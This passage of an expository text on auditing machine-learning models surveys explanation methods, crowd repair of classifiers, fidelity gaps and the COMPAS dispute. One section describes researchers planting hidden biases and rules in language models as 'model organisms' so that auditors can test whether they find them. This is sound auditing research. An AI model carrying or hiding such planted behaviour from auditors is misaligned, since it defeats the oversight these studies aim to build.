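queries. Here $\epsilon$ is the error that the auditor will tolerate, $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it, and *DS* measures how complicated the differences between the groups can be. If *DS* is 10 and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05, *n* is 288, and halving $\epsilon$ doubles it. They also extend the method to companies that change some of their answers to hide a disparity, provided that they corrupt fewer than half on average.

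The probes still require the auditor to know each person's group. They also compare decisions without checking them against outcomes, so they could not have found the lender's poor calibration.

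## Do people find flaws that are known to be there?

In an experiment, researchers can plant a flaw in a model, or train the model on data with a known flaw, and then count how many people find it with the help of an explanation. A case report, such as the story of Amazon's recruiting tool, starts instead with a flaw that somebody noticed.

They can also count false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who objects to every model will catch every defective one. Suppose 100 people each review one model, and half of the models are defective. The explanation looks useful if 30 of the 50 people with a defective model object to it, but much less useful if 25 of the 50 people with a sound model also object.

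An experimenter who plants a flaw, rather than choosing data that already contain one, can check that the model depends on it before showing anyone the explanation. This check is useful because a model may ignore a pattern in its training data, as RoBERTa did with several that UNMASK found. But planted flaws may be cruder than natural ones, and so easier to find.

The experiments below used text and images, not purchases or likes.

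### Switching off features by majority vote

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested whether ordinary people can repair a text classifier by reading a summary of it. The classifiers were small convolutional networks that slide 30 detectors along a text. The detectors respond to phrases of two, three or four words, and the network keeps only each detector's strongest response. This turns a text into 30 numbers, or features, which a last layer weighs for each class, much as a linear model weighs Facebook likes.

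For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it in the training texts, with stronger phrases in larger type. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his". For each cloud, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose the class it suited or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature supported in the model, the researchers switched the feature off:

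$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr)$$

Here *f* contains the 30 feature values, *W* contains their weights, and *b* contains a constant for each class. Softmax turns the results into probabilities. *Q* starts as a table of ones and multiplies *W* entry by entry, so setting a column of *Q* to zero removes a feature. The researchers then retrained the last layer on the original data.

Comparison with the model's weights revealed the flaws, so the workers did not have to notice them. The workers also did not see which class the model linked a feature to, so they could not invent a reason for the link afterwards, as readers of the personality rules could.

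The first experiment tested whether the workers' judgements were any good. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would be accidents of the sample. They ranked the features by how well the workers' answers matched the model's use of them, then disabled ten at a time. The original models had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.732. Disabling the top ten features, which best matched the workers' answers, lowered it the most, to 0.676, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710. Without the bottom ten it rose to 0.743, but that rise is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

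This did not work for another kind of network, which processes the words in sequence. Switching off its middle ten features did more harm than switching off the top ten. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds described these features inaccurately.

### Names as evidence of atheism

"Using Global Explanations to Find Spurious Trends, Overfitting and Social Bias in Models of Behavioural Data" includes a test on spurious trends, which used classifiers trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Researchers already knew that these posts contain accidental cues. The word clouds for atheism were full of people's names, such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider".

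The workers' votes switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts from the same newsgroups, so a developer who judged the repair by an ordinary held-out test would have rejected it. But macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, where the names were no help.

This is good evidence that a crowd reading a global explanation can remove a spurious trend. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had switched off 14 features at random for comparison, since a model with fewer features might do better on new data anyway.

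The gains were much smaller for classifiers trained on clothing reviews, which have no such obvious accidental patterns. The workers rejected six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appears in happy reviews of children's clothes. Macro F1 on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

### When the crowd made the bias worse

The researchers also tested the method on two data sets with a known gender bias. One contains biographies of surgeons and nurses. The other contains abusive and harmless messages, and models trained on it often label harmless messages about women as abusive.

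They measured bias by how far the error rates for texts that mention men or women differ from the overall rate. For false positives, the gap is

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

where *FPR* is the share of negative cases that the model labels positive. Suppose it labels 5% of surgeons as nurses overall, but 20% of those whose biographies contain words like "she" and 2% of those with words like "he". The gap is then 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The gap for false negatives works in the same way.

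The researchers firmly told the workers not to treat gender terms as a sign of either class. They also asked one annotator to apply a stricter rule and switch off every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender term, whatever else the phrases were about.

| Data | Who chose | Features switched off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
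| Biographies | crowd | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive messages | nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive messages | crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive messages | one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the crowd reduced both gaps with little loss in performance. But it kept features for phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which reveal both a profession and a gender. The annotator switched these off, which reduced the gaps further.

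On the abusive messages, the crowd's choices increased the false-positive gap by almost a third. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, so the workers judged these features relevant to abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not expect the bias to rise and do not fully explain it. Retraining may have given those features more weight once others were gone. The stricter rule reduced both gaps, but it removed more than half of the features and lowered macro F1 by four points.

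A majority vote seems to work well for a feature unrelated to the task, like a name. It works badly for a feature that mixes a good reason with a bad one, because people see the good reason and keep the feature.

The method also takes much more work for larger models. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so ten answers for each would mean 7,680 answers instead of 300.

### Shrinking the last layer

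Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the amount of reading by changing the model. They kept a network's features but replaced its last layer with one that uses only a few of them. For the simple case of predicting a number, their method, the elastic net, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

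*X* holds the feature values for *N* cases, *y* the correct answers and $\beta$ the weights. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. The last part of the second term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. With this penalty, an image classifier used only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

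To test whether this helped people, the researchers showed workers five features that the model used for an unnamed class, each with its weight and pictures of what activates it. The workers then had to choose which of three photographs the model would most strongly assign to that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original one, compared with 33% for guessing. People can evidently learn something about a model's behaviour from a short summary of one class, but the researchers did not ask them whether that behaviour was sensible.

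The researchers themselves found a flaw in a version of BERT that detects toxic comments. Earlier developers had retrained it because the original treated identity words, such as names of religions and nationalities, as evidence of toxicity. In the retrained version with a sparse layer, those words no longer appeared in the word clouds for toxicity but made up 43% of the words in the clouds for non-toxic comments, so the retraining seemed to have overcorrected.

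Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score fell by three to six points. The direction of the change supports their reading of the clouds, but the examples are borderline cases that started at 0.51 or 0.52, so the drop was enough to change the label. The readers were also experts who already knew that identity words had been a problem in the original model.

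### Learning that "Chicago" means fake

Most people know roughly what an abusive message looks like, but they know much less that would help them judge many predictions from behavioural data, such as predictions of personality from payments. Experiments on fake hotel reviews are closer to this second case, because people can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, while models do it well.

The usual data set has 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. Half are from TripAdvisor, and workers who had never stayed at the hotels invented the rest. Models associate the word "Chicago", among other words, with fake reviews. This is plausible because somebody who imagines a stay may name the city, while a real guest would mention particular places. But the cue may fail elsewhere, since a genuine guest at a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a comparison.

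In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people what a linear model had learned from these reviews. Some of their 480 participants read a list of guidelines, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Others studied ten reviews with the ten most important words highlighted, and some did both. Then everyone judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy after training was around 60%, compared with 86% for the model. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no training.

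A smaller study, in which 16 students thought aloud, helps to explain why. Seven of the 12 who had seen highlighted examples simply memorised words or matched patterns. One of them said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted certain words, and they made up reasons that helped them remember.

The students used the "Chicago" cue even though they did not understand it, which suggests that explanations may not prompt people to object. But the experiment gave them little reason to doubt the cue. Their task was to judge reviews, not the model, and the model had classified all ten training examples correctly. The test reviews were about the same Chicago hotels, so relying on the cue helped them.

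In a second experiment, people's accuracy rose to about 70% when the highlights also showed which class each word supported and stayed visible during the test. In a third, explanations from the linear model helped people more than explanations from BERT, although BERT was more accurate.

### Fooling a model without being able to predict it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same reviews to test how well people understood the model itself. Its 173 participants first guessed whether the model would call a review fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer, which they could see change as they typed. The edits had to preserve what the review conveyed about the stay, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff.

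After every two training reviews, participants edited a test review without an explanation. One group never saw explanations. Two groups saw local explanations of BERT, made with LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one text) or Integrated Gradients.

The other two groups saw explanations from a linear surrogate. Arora and colleagues had trained it to copy BERT's labels on another 13,700 hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88% of them. One group saw the surrogate's weights as highlights in each review. The other also got a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label, which is a simple global explanation. The table shows the results for BERT.

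| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the surrogate | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Highlights and word lists from the surrogate | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The word lists helped people manipulate BERT. Participants who saw them lowered its confidence by 14 points more than those who saw no explanation, and about one in five edits used a word from the lists. Neither kind of local explanation made a significant difference on the test reviews.

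But no explanation significantly improved people's guesses about BERT's output, which were only slightly better than chance. Predicting a model's output is harder than fooling the model because you have to weigh all the words in a review against each other, rather than just know a few that change the output. The workers in the image study did better, but they could see the features and only had to choose among three photographs.

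An auditor looking for a spurious trend may not need to predict the model's outputs, so the editing result is encouraging. But the researchers had planted no flaw and did not ask whether the listed words were good evidence. A participant could lower BERT's confidence by deleting a word without considering whether the model should use it.

### Explanations that people prefer

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (October 2026) shows that a pleasing explanation can be far from an audit. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its decisions using the cues these people had mentioned, such as contradictions, generic praise or awkward grammar.

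A group of 166 online shoppers compared these written explanations with highlighted words on six reviews, using a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanations much better). The written explanations scored 1.31 for being easy to understand, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. These ratings were so closely correlated that participants may mostly have been expressing one overall preference.

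The two kinds of explanation described different models, because the highlights came from a separate classifier. The researchers say the prompt was not meant to reproduce a classifier's internal logic. ChatGPT had also labelled all the reviews correctly, so there were no mistakes to find. The result may be useful for helping shoppers, which was the researchers' aim, but this kind of explanation is risky for an auditor. If a model relied on "Chicago", an explanation written around cues that people find sensible might leave that out, and readers would trust the model more.

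### Tags, stripes and blur

The clearest test of whether people find flaws without being warned about them used images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

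They then measured whether each model relied on the signal. For a signal *c* planted in class *j*, the spurious score is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\bigl(\text{label}(x + c) = j \mid \text{label}(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

A model's score is the probability that adding the signal to an image it had not assigned to the class makes it assign the image to that class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as defective, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and signal counted as sound.

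The researchers compared three kinds of explanation. Heat maps score how much each part of one image contributed to the model's prediction. Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction for one image. Both are local methods. The third, TCAV, is global because it tests how strongly a whole class depends on a concept. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as hospital tags. TCAV then finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates these images from others, and measures how much the class score changes along that direction.

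The researchers scored how similar two heat maps look, with 1 meaning identical. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The last column gives the range of scores across four ways of making heat maps, for hand X-rays with the tag.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desired value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | the defective model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | high | 0.65 to 0.81 |
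| Cause for concern | the defective and sound models' maps of an image without the tag | low | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| False alarm | the defective and sound models' maps of a tagged image | low | 0.51 to 0.68 |

The maps marked the tag when the image contained one. They also tended to mark it for the sound model, which did not use it, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that it relied on the tag. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

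Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that heat maps of ordinary images would not alert anyone to an unknown signal. The scores alone don't establish this, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which by the researchers' rule means the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But a reader who sees only one model has nothing to compare its map with, and two sound models might also produce different maps.

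TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores for the defective and sound models did not differ significantly. A global method can therefore miss a planted flaw if the user has to name the flaw first. The hate-speech experiments had the same limitation because their scores depended on a list of identity words.

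### Telling half of the readers what to look for

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, warned |
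|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No group rejected the defective model without a warning that there might be a problem, and even with one, only the people who used TCAV did, with a median rating of 2. Despite the warning, those who saw only the model's predictions rated the defective model higher than the sound one.

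The results for people without a warning are slightly better than the paper's title suggests. With heat maps or TCAV, their median rating was one point lower for the defective model than for the sound one, while without explanations the two ratings were the same. The explanations may have made some people uneasy, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and a developer who got it from a reviewer would probably go ahead. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating as much as the defective model's, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

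### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between kinds of explanation. In a test with artificial heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, while a perfect explanation scored 1.

They propose replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective models and 100 sound ones on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it found no usable information. The artificial noise scored 51% and the perfect heat maps 82%.

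Real explanation methods scored well above 50%. On one set of shapes, heat maps scored between 72% and 83%, depending on the signal, and influential training images scored between 80% and 89%. On the other set, heat maps scored 99% to 100%. They did almost as well on images that did not contain the signal and were not from the affected class, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of a problem in those maps.

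The reply shows that explanations can contain information about a flaw that people cannot see, but not that anyone can use them to find an unknown flaw. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into defective and sound, and all the defective ones had the same planted signal. An auditor with a single model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such collection. The classifier also only labels a model as defective or sound, which gives a developer little idea what to repair. Both groups could be right, since one tested what people notice and the other tested what a trained program can extract.

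### Planting a flaw can damage the model

Researchers can plant more realistic flaws in language models. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. One model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients.

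To check that a model had learned the intended bias, the researchers counted how often it chose the biased answer in cases that mentioned the characteristic and in versions of those cases that didn't. A successfully biased model chooses that answer often in the first set and rarely in the second. A model that chooses it often in both may have learned to diagnose everyone with arthritis.

They worried most about what else the training had changed. In an earlier collection, each model decided whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. Its developers had trained some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one produced no reasons when an auditor asked for them. An auditor who fails to find the rule in such a model has learned little about auditing normal ones. Training can also make a flaw too easy to find, for example by leaving traces of the planted topic in the model's internal numbers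 even when the text is about something else.

One remedy is to mix the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

The planted behaviour is at full strength at *q* = 1 and gone at *q* = 0. A value in between may keep most of the behaviour while restoring the model's other abilities.

The researchers also reran an audit of 19 models with harmless planted quirks, using the logit lens, which translates a model's internal numbers into words. It tended to reveal more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An AI agent trying to discover the medical biases also tended to do better when the model had kept more of its abilities and normal style. How often a method finds a planted flaw therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted it. This could also apply to a model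 trained on shopping records, where an artificial trend may be stronger or tidier than a real one.

### Which results bear on behavioural data?

The experiments differ in what people had to do and in how much they knew beforehand.

| Study | Flaw | Task | Did people know what to look for? | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | names and gender bias in real text | match word clouds to classes | for gender, yes; for names, no | word clouds |
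| Wong and colleagues | none in the test with workers | predict the model's choice | not applicable | features used for one class |
| Lai and colleagues | "Chicago" as a cue | judge reviews | no | guidelines |
| Arora and colleagues | none planted | predict and manipulate the model | not applicable | word lists |
| Adebayo and colleagues | planted image signals | decide whether to recommend a model | half of them | TCAV only |
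| Cardozo and colleagues | planted image signals | no people took part | the classifier had labelled examples | none |

The word-cloud experiments are closest to the metafeature rules, because phrases and liked pages are both sparse, and a word cloud makes a group of phrases readable. The voting procedure would be easy to copy. Ten people could look at a group of pages and say which label it suits, without knowing how the model uses it. When a model predicts gender from likes, this might well expose groups that are linked to a gender only by accident. When a model predicts conscientiousness from payments, most people would not know which label a group suits, and a majority vote could throw out good evidence along with bad. The experiment on abusive messages also suggests that voters would keep a group that mixes useful pages with proxies.

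The word lists that helped people manipulate BERT would probably be less useful for page likes. Hotel reviews share a lot of vocabulary, so a list of 40 words can affect many of them, but few people would have liked any of the pages on a list of 40. None of these studies tested a list of metafeatures.

The image results are harder to transfer to behavioural data. Heat maps rely on people seeing at a glance whether a highlighted area belongs to a dog. A row of purchases has no picture to check, and many flaws in such data are more like the blur than the tag. For example, when Gazelle changed the default answer on its form, no single customer's record looked odd.

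Extracted rules have an advantage over TCAV because the reader doesn't have to name a suspicious concept first. The tree selects the features, so the rules can include one that nobody expected, such as Square Cash. TCAV's failure on unknown signals therefore doesn't mean that rules would fail too. To find out, researchers could plant a temporary trend in purchase records, check that a model relies on it, and show the extracted rules to shop managers without a warning. They would also need to show a sound model's rules to other managers and count how many object.

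## How far does the summary describe the model?

Those managers would be reading rules extracted from a model. If the rules describe the model badly, even a manager who understands them perfectly may miss real flaws or object to flaws the model doesn't have.

The usual safeguard is to measure fidelity, but a high average can hide a complete failure in one group. Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it for 98% of a majority of 900 and 40% of a minority of 100. They agree on 882 + 40 = 922 people, so fidelity is 92.2%. The decisions could look like this:

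| Group | People | Approved by the model | Approved by the surrogate | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 540 | 540 | 882 |
| Minority | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The model rejects every minority applicant, but the surrogate approves 60% of each group, so a reviewer who checked the surrogate's rules for unequal treatment would find none. This mismatch could happen if the model identifies minority applicants from dozens of weak proxies, none of them useful enough to be one of the few splits in a short tree.

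Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove how the two approval gaps are related:

$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_0$$

*E* is the surrogate and *B* the black-box model. Each gap is the approval rate of group 1 minus that of group 0, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of the surrogate's decision minus the model's within a group. Here the minority's average is +0.6 and the majority's is 0, so the surrogate misstates the gap by 60 points. If the surrogate had wrongly approved 30 minority applicants and wrongly refused another 30, the errors would have cancelled out and the gap would have been correct, even though the surrogate matched the model's decisions for only 40% of the minority. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the disagreements in each group as well as their number.

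### Measured gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured such differences on four data sets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, then copied both models with a small decision tree and with a GAM, which has one curve per input. The table shows how many percentage points the fidelity for the worst-described group fell below the average.

| Prediction | Groups | Regression, GAM | Regression, tree | Network, GAM | Network, tree |
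|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 sexes | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Student passes the bar exam | 5 races | 0.9 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | 2 races | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Thirteen of the 16 differences are 1.5 points or less, and the three larger ones all come from the bar exam data. Those data have five groups, and the worst of five will look bad partly by chance, especially if some are small. For LIME, which explains one case at a time, the largest difference was 21.4 points, also on the bar exam data. Average fidelity can be badly misleading for a group, but it wasn't in most of these tests.

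The group that the tree describes worst isn't always the minority. On the income data, the tree's match with the network was 3.4 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 1.1 points below the average for everyone. The sex with the lower match must therefore make up about two thirds of the people.

When one label is rare, the share of matching labels can also understate a gap between groups. On the intensive-care data, the tree's agreement with the logistic regression differed between the sexes by only 1.2 points when measured as the share of matching labels, but by 8.1 points when measured as an AUC. The regression's own AUC differed between the sexes by 3.6 points, so by this measure the explanation was more unequal than the model.

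Training the tree on equal numbers of cases from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups, and it substantially increased the gap for the regression on intensive-care patients. Making the model fairer also had mixed results. After the researchers reduced the network's racial bias on the bar exam data, the average difference in the tree's fidelity between races fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the difference in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

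Fidelity can also vary between groups of cases that aren't protected groups. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate of a neural network that predicts Californian house prices had a fidelity score of about 0.65 on ordinary and high-income districts, but 0.289 on low-income ones. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network on ordinary districts and better on high-income ones, although its fidelity was about the same on both. A steady fidelity score therefore doesn't show whether the model itself still predicts well.

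The same thing happens around a single case. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local surrogate matched its model much better far from the case being explained than close to it. The average looked good because most of the sampled points were far away. The paper recommends checking fidelity in the regions that matter for the intended use and comparing it with the fidelity of a simple reference predictor, much like comparing the rules' score with the score from giving everybody the same label.

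None of this work used page likes or purchases, and the largest of Balagopalan and colleagues' tables had 49 inputs. But the check is easy to copy, because anyone who reports the fidelity of extracted rules could also report it separately for women and men, for people with few likes and many, and for each rule. A company can also deliberately choose an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair, which researchers call "fairwashing", so an auditor should not simply accept the company's explanation.

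### When several sets of rules fit equally well

Even if the rules match the model well in every group, they may include inputs the model doesn't use. For example, a model might label Facebook users by gender using pages about cooking but not pages about interior design. Many people who like one kind of page also like the other, so a rule about cooking might match the model's label for 820 of 1,000 users, and a rule about interior design for 821. The tree-building program would keep the interior design rule, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model relies on interior design. With another sample of users, the cooking rule might match better. This is probably one reason Ramon and colleagues' rules changed so much from sample to sample.

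Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. A "Rashomon set" contains all the models of some type that perform almost as well as the best. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, define it for rule sets *S* as those with

$$\text{share of cases wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules} \le \theta$$

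Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra rule and $\theta$ is the worst total they accept. The Rashomon sets in their experiments contained up to 100 million rule sets. On records of defendants from Broward County, rule sets with similar accuracy differed widely in how equally they treated people of different races.

They accepted a generous range of accuracy, however, from 56% to 65%. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right for about 55% of these defendants, so the worst rule sets were hardly better than that. The rule sets also predicted real outcomes rather than a model's labels. But the same definition works for surrogates if you replace the outcomes with the model's labels, and an auditor could again find one good set of rules that treats the races equally and another that doesn't.

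Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, suggest reporting the range of an input's importance across all the models that perform nearly as well as a chosen reference model. They use a version of permutation importance that divides the loss after shuffling the input by the original loss, so 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the input and 2 means that shuffling it doubles the loss. If the range for an input is 1.0 to 1.4, some good surrogate ignores it and another depends on it, so a rule that mentions the input is weak evidence that the black box uses it. If the range is 1.3 to 1.8, every good surrogate needs the input, which is much better evidence that the black box uses it or something closely related.

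This reasoning requires at least one surrogate to rely on the input exactly as much as the black box does, which nobody can check from the outside. An auditor who can run the model can more directly change the input and see whether the output changes. In the example, removing a user's interior-design likes would leave the model's score unchanged.

### Inputs that carry the same information

The Rashomon effect is strongest when inputs overlap. If exactly the same people like two pages, a linear model that adds 2 points for the pair could give each page 1 point, give 2 to the first and 0 to the second, or give 5 to the first and −3 to the second. All three models make identical predictions for these people, but a reader of the third might think that the second page counts against the label.

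*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of overlapping inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, though any two of these are possible together. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Suppose two equally good models exist, one relying more on input A and the other more on input B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give the same order for both. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, so a tie is not allowed.

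How unequally two overlapping inputs share credit depends on the type of model. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, can give one of them all the credit. Random forests split it more evenly as the number of trees grows. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. An idealised formula for this method gives a credit ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two inputs, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other. The paper adds a correction to this formula for real models.

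It is often sensible to accept ties and credit a group of overlapping pages as a whole, which removes the need to choose between them.

Shuffling one of several overlapping inputs also creates unrealistic cases, as Molnar and colleagues warn. Suppose that of 10,000 people, 500 like both a magazine's page and the page for its app, and nobody likes only one. If you shuffle the second column, you can expect about these numbers:

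| Likes | Before shuffling | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages | 500 | 25 |
| Only the magazine | 0 | 475 |
| Only the app | 0 | 475 |
| Neither | 9,500 | 9,025 |

Shuffling gives 950 people combinations of inputs that never occur. The importance score depends entirely on how the model handles these people, and nothing in its training determined that.

Fisher and colleagues describe an alternative that measures only the information an input adds to the others. In this example, you could shuffle the app column separately among people who like the magazine and among those who don't. Nothing would change, so the app page would have no importance, and neither would the magazine page. That is correct for each page alone, but a reader might conclude that the model ignores both. Shuffling the two columns together would measure how much the model relies on the pair, without creating impossible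 combinations of likes.

### COMPAS and the shape of age

A long dispute about COMPAS, the secret defendant score whose curves Tan and colleagues compared with real outcomes, also centres on overlapping inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts who got a medium or high score. Its inputs were race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The regression was in effect a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the output of a complicated one.

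The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. That figure applies to a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and doesn't reoffend. For him, the regression gives a probability of a higher score of 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. The relative difference is smaller for people who are likely to get a higher score anyway.

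Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the apparent effect of race may come from the way ProPublica handled age, because its regression had only three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). If the score falls steeply with age within a band, and one racial group is younger than the other within that band, the difference in scores can appear in the regression as an effect of race. For example, suppose a score does not use race and flags 80% of people aged 18 to 21 and 40% of those aged 22 to 24. If three quarters of the under-25s in one group are 18 to 21, and only one quarter in the other, the score flags 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. A surrogate with a single band for under-25s would show a large effect of race.

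To find out how COMPAS treats age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against it. Because the score comes from a formula, the lowest score at each age should belong to people with the least risky answers to everything else, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. The formula in the COMPAS guide gives age a single weight, which would make that edge a straight line. The edge was bent, with the score falling by 0.056 points per year up to the age of about 33, 0.033 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that.

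They then subtracted this curve and tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history, with and without race. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are taken into account.

"Weak" may understate the effect of race, though. Adding race reduced the error in all eight reported comparisons, by 2% to 3%. In the linear model, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. A constant difference of about 0.22 points between two equally large groups would produce that fall, and this difference is about as large as the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33. Coots and colleagues' study of lending also showed that race and gender can add almost nothing to a model's accuracy and still matter for how it treats people.

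This doesn't mean that COMPAS uses race. Rudin and colleagues lacked the answers to the 12 questionnaire items about work and education and the ten about drugs, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. They also criticise Tan and colleagues for fitting curves with so many inputs missing. Their own method avoids part of this problem but relies on assumptions about the lower edge, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

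ProPublica has a good case on several points. Its best-known finding comes from simple counts rather than the regression, so the shape of the age curve can't change it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had a medium or high score. Among those who did, 28% of Black people and 48% of white people had a low score. ProPublica also wrote, in reply to criticism from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar defendants, which is different from claiming that race is an input. This reply came before the argument about age and doesn't address it.

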